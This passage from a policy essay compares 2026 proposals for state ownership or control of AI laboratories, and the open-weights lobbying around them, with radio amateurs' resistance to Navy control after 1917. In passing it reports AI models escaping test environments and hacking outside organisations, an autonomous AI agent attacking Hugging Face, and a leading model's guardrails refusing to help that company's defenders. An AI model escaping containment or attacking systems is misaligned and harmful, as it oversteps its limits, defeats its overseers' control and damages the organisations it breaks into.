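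### Proposals for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most detailed ownership proposal in June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock that an independent commission would manage. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the shares would carry votes, so the public would help decide how the technology developed. His bill had no cosponsors when Fortune (2026) reported on it.

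Trump has talked about a much weaker form of ownership. Columbia Gorge News reported that in June he said his administration would "look into" a government stake in AI firms. When TIME later asked him about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The model would be the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat. A stake on those terms would give the government a share of the profits but little control.

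Others have gone further. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not hold. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI, though Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) says the phrase confuses state ownership with keeping Italian data under Italian control.

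Of these, the Sanders bill is probably the closest Congress has come to considering something like Daniels's plan. But it would leave several half-public companies competing with one another, whereas Daniels wanted a single naval operator. The June order on Fable 5 is a better guide to how control might arrive, because it worked immediately and under existing law.

### What open-model communities have won

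Volunteers and non-profit groups have joined most of the recent fights over open models, nearly always alongside companies with more money. The largest was over California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. No hobbyist could afford to train such a model, but many adapted models that Meta gave away. These hobbyists feared that Meta would stop releasing models if it could be held responsible for what other people did with them.

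State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, met some of these objections by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and making people who fine-tuned a model responsible for it only if they spent at least $10 million. Three open-model organisations still criticised the bill together: EleutherAI, a research group that began among volunteers on the chat service Discord; Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser; and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

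Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones. Although the veto protected hobbyists, his objection gave little reason to leave them alone, since they use small models.

Non-commercial groups probably had more influence on a federal report that year. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked the public whether the government should restrict open weights, and more than 300 people and organisations replied. In July 2024 it advised the government to monitor the risks but impose no restrictions for now. It based this advice on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and the internet. University and non-profit researchers had done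 much to develop that idea. However, companies made similar arguments, and the report was not binding.

In Europe, EleutherAI and LAION, a German non-profit whose volunteers assemble training data, joined Hugging Face, the software-hosting company GitHub and others in 2023 to ask for lighter treatment of open-source AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open models from some of its paperwork. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Even Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of that. The volunteers got roughly what they had asked for, but the French government and the Paris company Mistral were also pressing for lighter rules.

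Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law lets the state restrict the lawful use of privately owned computers only where the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling public interest. The Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state, promoted the law, and hobbyists played little visible part. Such laws could protect a home computer from a state legislature but not from the federal government, because federal law overrides state law.

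### The open-weights letter of 2026

The argument over restricting open weights returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that a White House official had accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, and that some officials had considered restricting open models. A trade group wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 startups, many of which relied on cheap foreign models. Two days later, on 24 July, a larger coalition published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

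The letter compared open-weight AI to the open-source software that volunteers and companies had built since the 1980s. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported thirty-two signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft closed the list at more than 270, all companies or organisations.

On 4 August the White House told AI companies that open-weight models would not have to go through its safety tests. *Победа открытых весов* ("The Victory of Open Weights"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, credits the letter with this. The timing fits, but the claim is too strong. The tests were voluntary, so the government gave up little by exempting open models, and a Chinese company could have ignored the tests anyway. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was also telling a conference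 that the administration wanted to support American open models. The letter may have helped officials like him against colleagues who wanted restrictions.

Hobbyists benefited from the decision but had little to do with it. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reports that the officials discussed the rules with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Meta and Nvidia had signed the letter and could speak for open models, but they publish or sell what hobbyists use for their own reasons.

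### Would the conditions of 1919 return?

AI hobbyists have no **national membership body** like the American Radio Relay League (ARRL). Hundreds of thousands of people subscribe to LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum for running models at home, but like Gernsback's Radio League, it has no fees or obligations. It has no elected president to send to a hearing. There is also no official list of hobbyists like the licence records the ARRL may have used to address its blue cards.

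Open-model hobbyists could raise an alarm much faster than the radio amateurs did, though. In January 2012 Wikipedia's volunteers blacked out its English edition for a day to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill, and congressional leaders shelved the bill two days later. Google and other companies had also campaigned against it. Open-model hobbyists don't run anything as prominent as Wikipedia, one of the world's most visited websites. They also lack the radio amateurs' record of service. A state that took over AI would want a few thousand specialists, most of whom already work for the companies, and would have little need for people who run models at home.

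Today's hobbyists have richer allies than the radio amateurs had, but those allies might not oppose a takeover of AI companies. American Marconi opposed Daniels because he wanted its stations. Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips, software and computing power, so they gain when many people run their own models. AI Central's *Cui Bono* makes this point about the letter's signatories and reports that one of them, Palantir, was building open models for government agencies with Nvidia. These firms would probably resist a ban on open weights. They have less reason to defend OpenAI or Anthropic against the government, though Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

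The laboratories might not resist a takeover either. Il Foglio quotes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI talk about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances. Karp competes with them for customers, so his account of their motives is suspect. But American Marconi was glad to sell Daniels its coast stations at a good price, and a laboratory with large debts to its suppliers could make a similar choice. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and he called for action against foreign companies that train on American models' answers.

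Hobbyists would find some sympathy in Congress, mostly for reasons unrelated to them. In 1918 members were angry with Daniels for spending money without their consent. Five Democratic senators made a comparable complaint on 4 August 2026, when they criticised "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models and asked for a law making tests of the most advanced ones permanent. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors, which suggests that few senators wanted public ownership.

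That sympathy might not extend to the models hobbyists use most. The strongest open-weight models come from China, and a bill to impose sanctions was advancing in Congress in late July, according to AI Central. Radio amateurs built their stations at home or bought them from American shops, so nobody could present their hobby as help to a rival power.

**The end of an emergency** is the condition whose absence would hurt hobbyists most. The committee tabled the Navy's bill two months after the Armistice, when the main reason for wartime control had gone. In 2026 alarm about AI was growing. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.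 A takeover would most likely follow an incident, which would put hobbyists in the position of the amateurs of April 1917, who took down their aerials and offered to help police their neighbours.

An AI emergency might also have no clear end. The wartime takeover powers of 1918 were to end with the peace treaty, but no treaty would mark the end of competition with China or the danger from cyberattacks. Trump has cited that competition to argue against slowing AI development, so a government that shared his view might take control of the laboratories to speed up their work.

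A government could easily offer hobbyists what Senator Watson offered amateurs in 1918, by taking over the laboratories and exempting everyone who trains models below a size that no hobbyist can reach. The EU's threshold would already exempt them, and Wiener's $10 million limit shows that a legislator will change a bill to protect people who adapt models. The state would give up almost nothing, and the offer might satisfy most people who run models at home and leave the companies to fight alone, much as Captain Todd's amendment was supposed to do.

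The exemption would be worth less than Watson's, however. An amateur who got his licence back could build his own station and improve it for years, but an AI hobbyist would still depend on companies for newer models. Hobbyists would also have to ask for a continued supply of open models.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes one way to provide that supply. The laboratories want relief from competition law so that they can co-operate on security. The think tank would grant it if they regularly published capable open-weight models that had passed independent safety evaluations. It presents the plan as a way to compete with China and assumes that the laboratories are private. But a government that owned them could make the same promise, and an organisation of hobbyists would do better to hold out for that promise than to accept a size limit.

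### Would resistance be a good thing?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the strongest recent argument for resisting a takeover. The government wanted a model without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse, and its refusal stood even though it lost the government's business. The managers of a state-owned laboratory would have had to obey, resign or be dismissed. The state also runs the police and the army, so a monopoly on the most capable AI would remove one of the obstacles to abusing them.

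In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that every revolution in communications has brought calls for central control in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. The Navy's campaign fits that pattern. But some demands for control were justified. The 1912 Act met one of them, helping ships' distress calls get through while leaving amateurs on the air.

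Sanders also fears concentrated power but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a handful of technology owners already decide how AI will change people's lives, and that public shares with votes would give everyone else a say. This is a serious objection to treating private ownership as a safeguard, but it depends on the commission that held the votes being independent. A president who controlled the commission would have the owners' power as well as his own. Maxim took a similar risk when he backed the 1917 bill.

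Hobbyists would be a weak check on such a state, since their models would be older and smaller than the state's. They could still run AI privately and study how models behave without needing an official's permission. The companies warned in the open-weights letter that a few closed models create single points of failure, and a single government laboratory would be a more extreme case.

The argument against resisting is that widely available models can do much more damage than spark transmitters did. A careless amateur could drown out a distress call, and people might have died as a result. But his interference reached only as far as his signal and stopped when he let go of the key, and the Navy could track him down.

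Nobody can track down every copy of a published model. Xinhua reports that the companies behind the letter admitted open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. Someone who used a model to break into a hospital's computers could do harm that lasted long after the model stopped running. Amodei also warns of biological attacks. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that insurance and damages work only when somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. Officials would have to act before the release of a model that could help someone kill thousands.

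Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. When an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, the company's security team first tried a leading American model, but its guardrails stopped it from helping, so the team turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, describes the incident in ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026). He has an interest in defending open models because his company hosts them, but the problem was real. A closed provider could also solve it by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did in April when it gave Mythos Preview to companies that run critical infrastructure.

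They can also point out that the break-ins OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed involved the companies' own models, not models hobbyists had downloaded. That weakens the claim that closed laboratories are safe, but it does not show that open copies are safer. If well-funded laboratories cannot always contain their models, an anonymous user with no safety staff is unlikely to do better.

How much this matters depends on how capable open models become compared with the defences against them. Today's small home models add little to what a criminal can already get elsewhere, so restricting hobbyists who run them would achieve almost nothing. The strongest open models are a harder case, because Epoch's Firefox test of GLM-5.3 suggests they already help attackers who move faster than users install updates.

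A takeover would be a poor remedy even for that danger, because it would not reach downloaded weights or Chinese publishers. Amodei's proposal to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, addresses the risk more directly, although it could not bind foreign developers who released their weights abroad. Hobbyists have good reasons to resist state ownership of the laboratories, but much weaker reasons to resist testing the few models that could do great harm.

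AI hobbyists would still have to care who wrote the tests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that established companies could capture the process and leave only a few approved models. That worry is reasonable, because the White House drew up its testing rules in private with the largest firms. Hobbyists could ask Congress, as the League did in 1919, to put the limits in the law, with a published threshold below which nobody needs permission.
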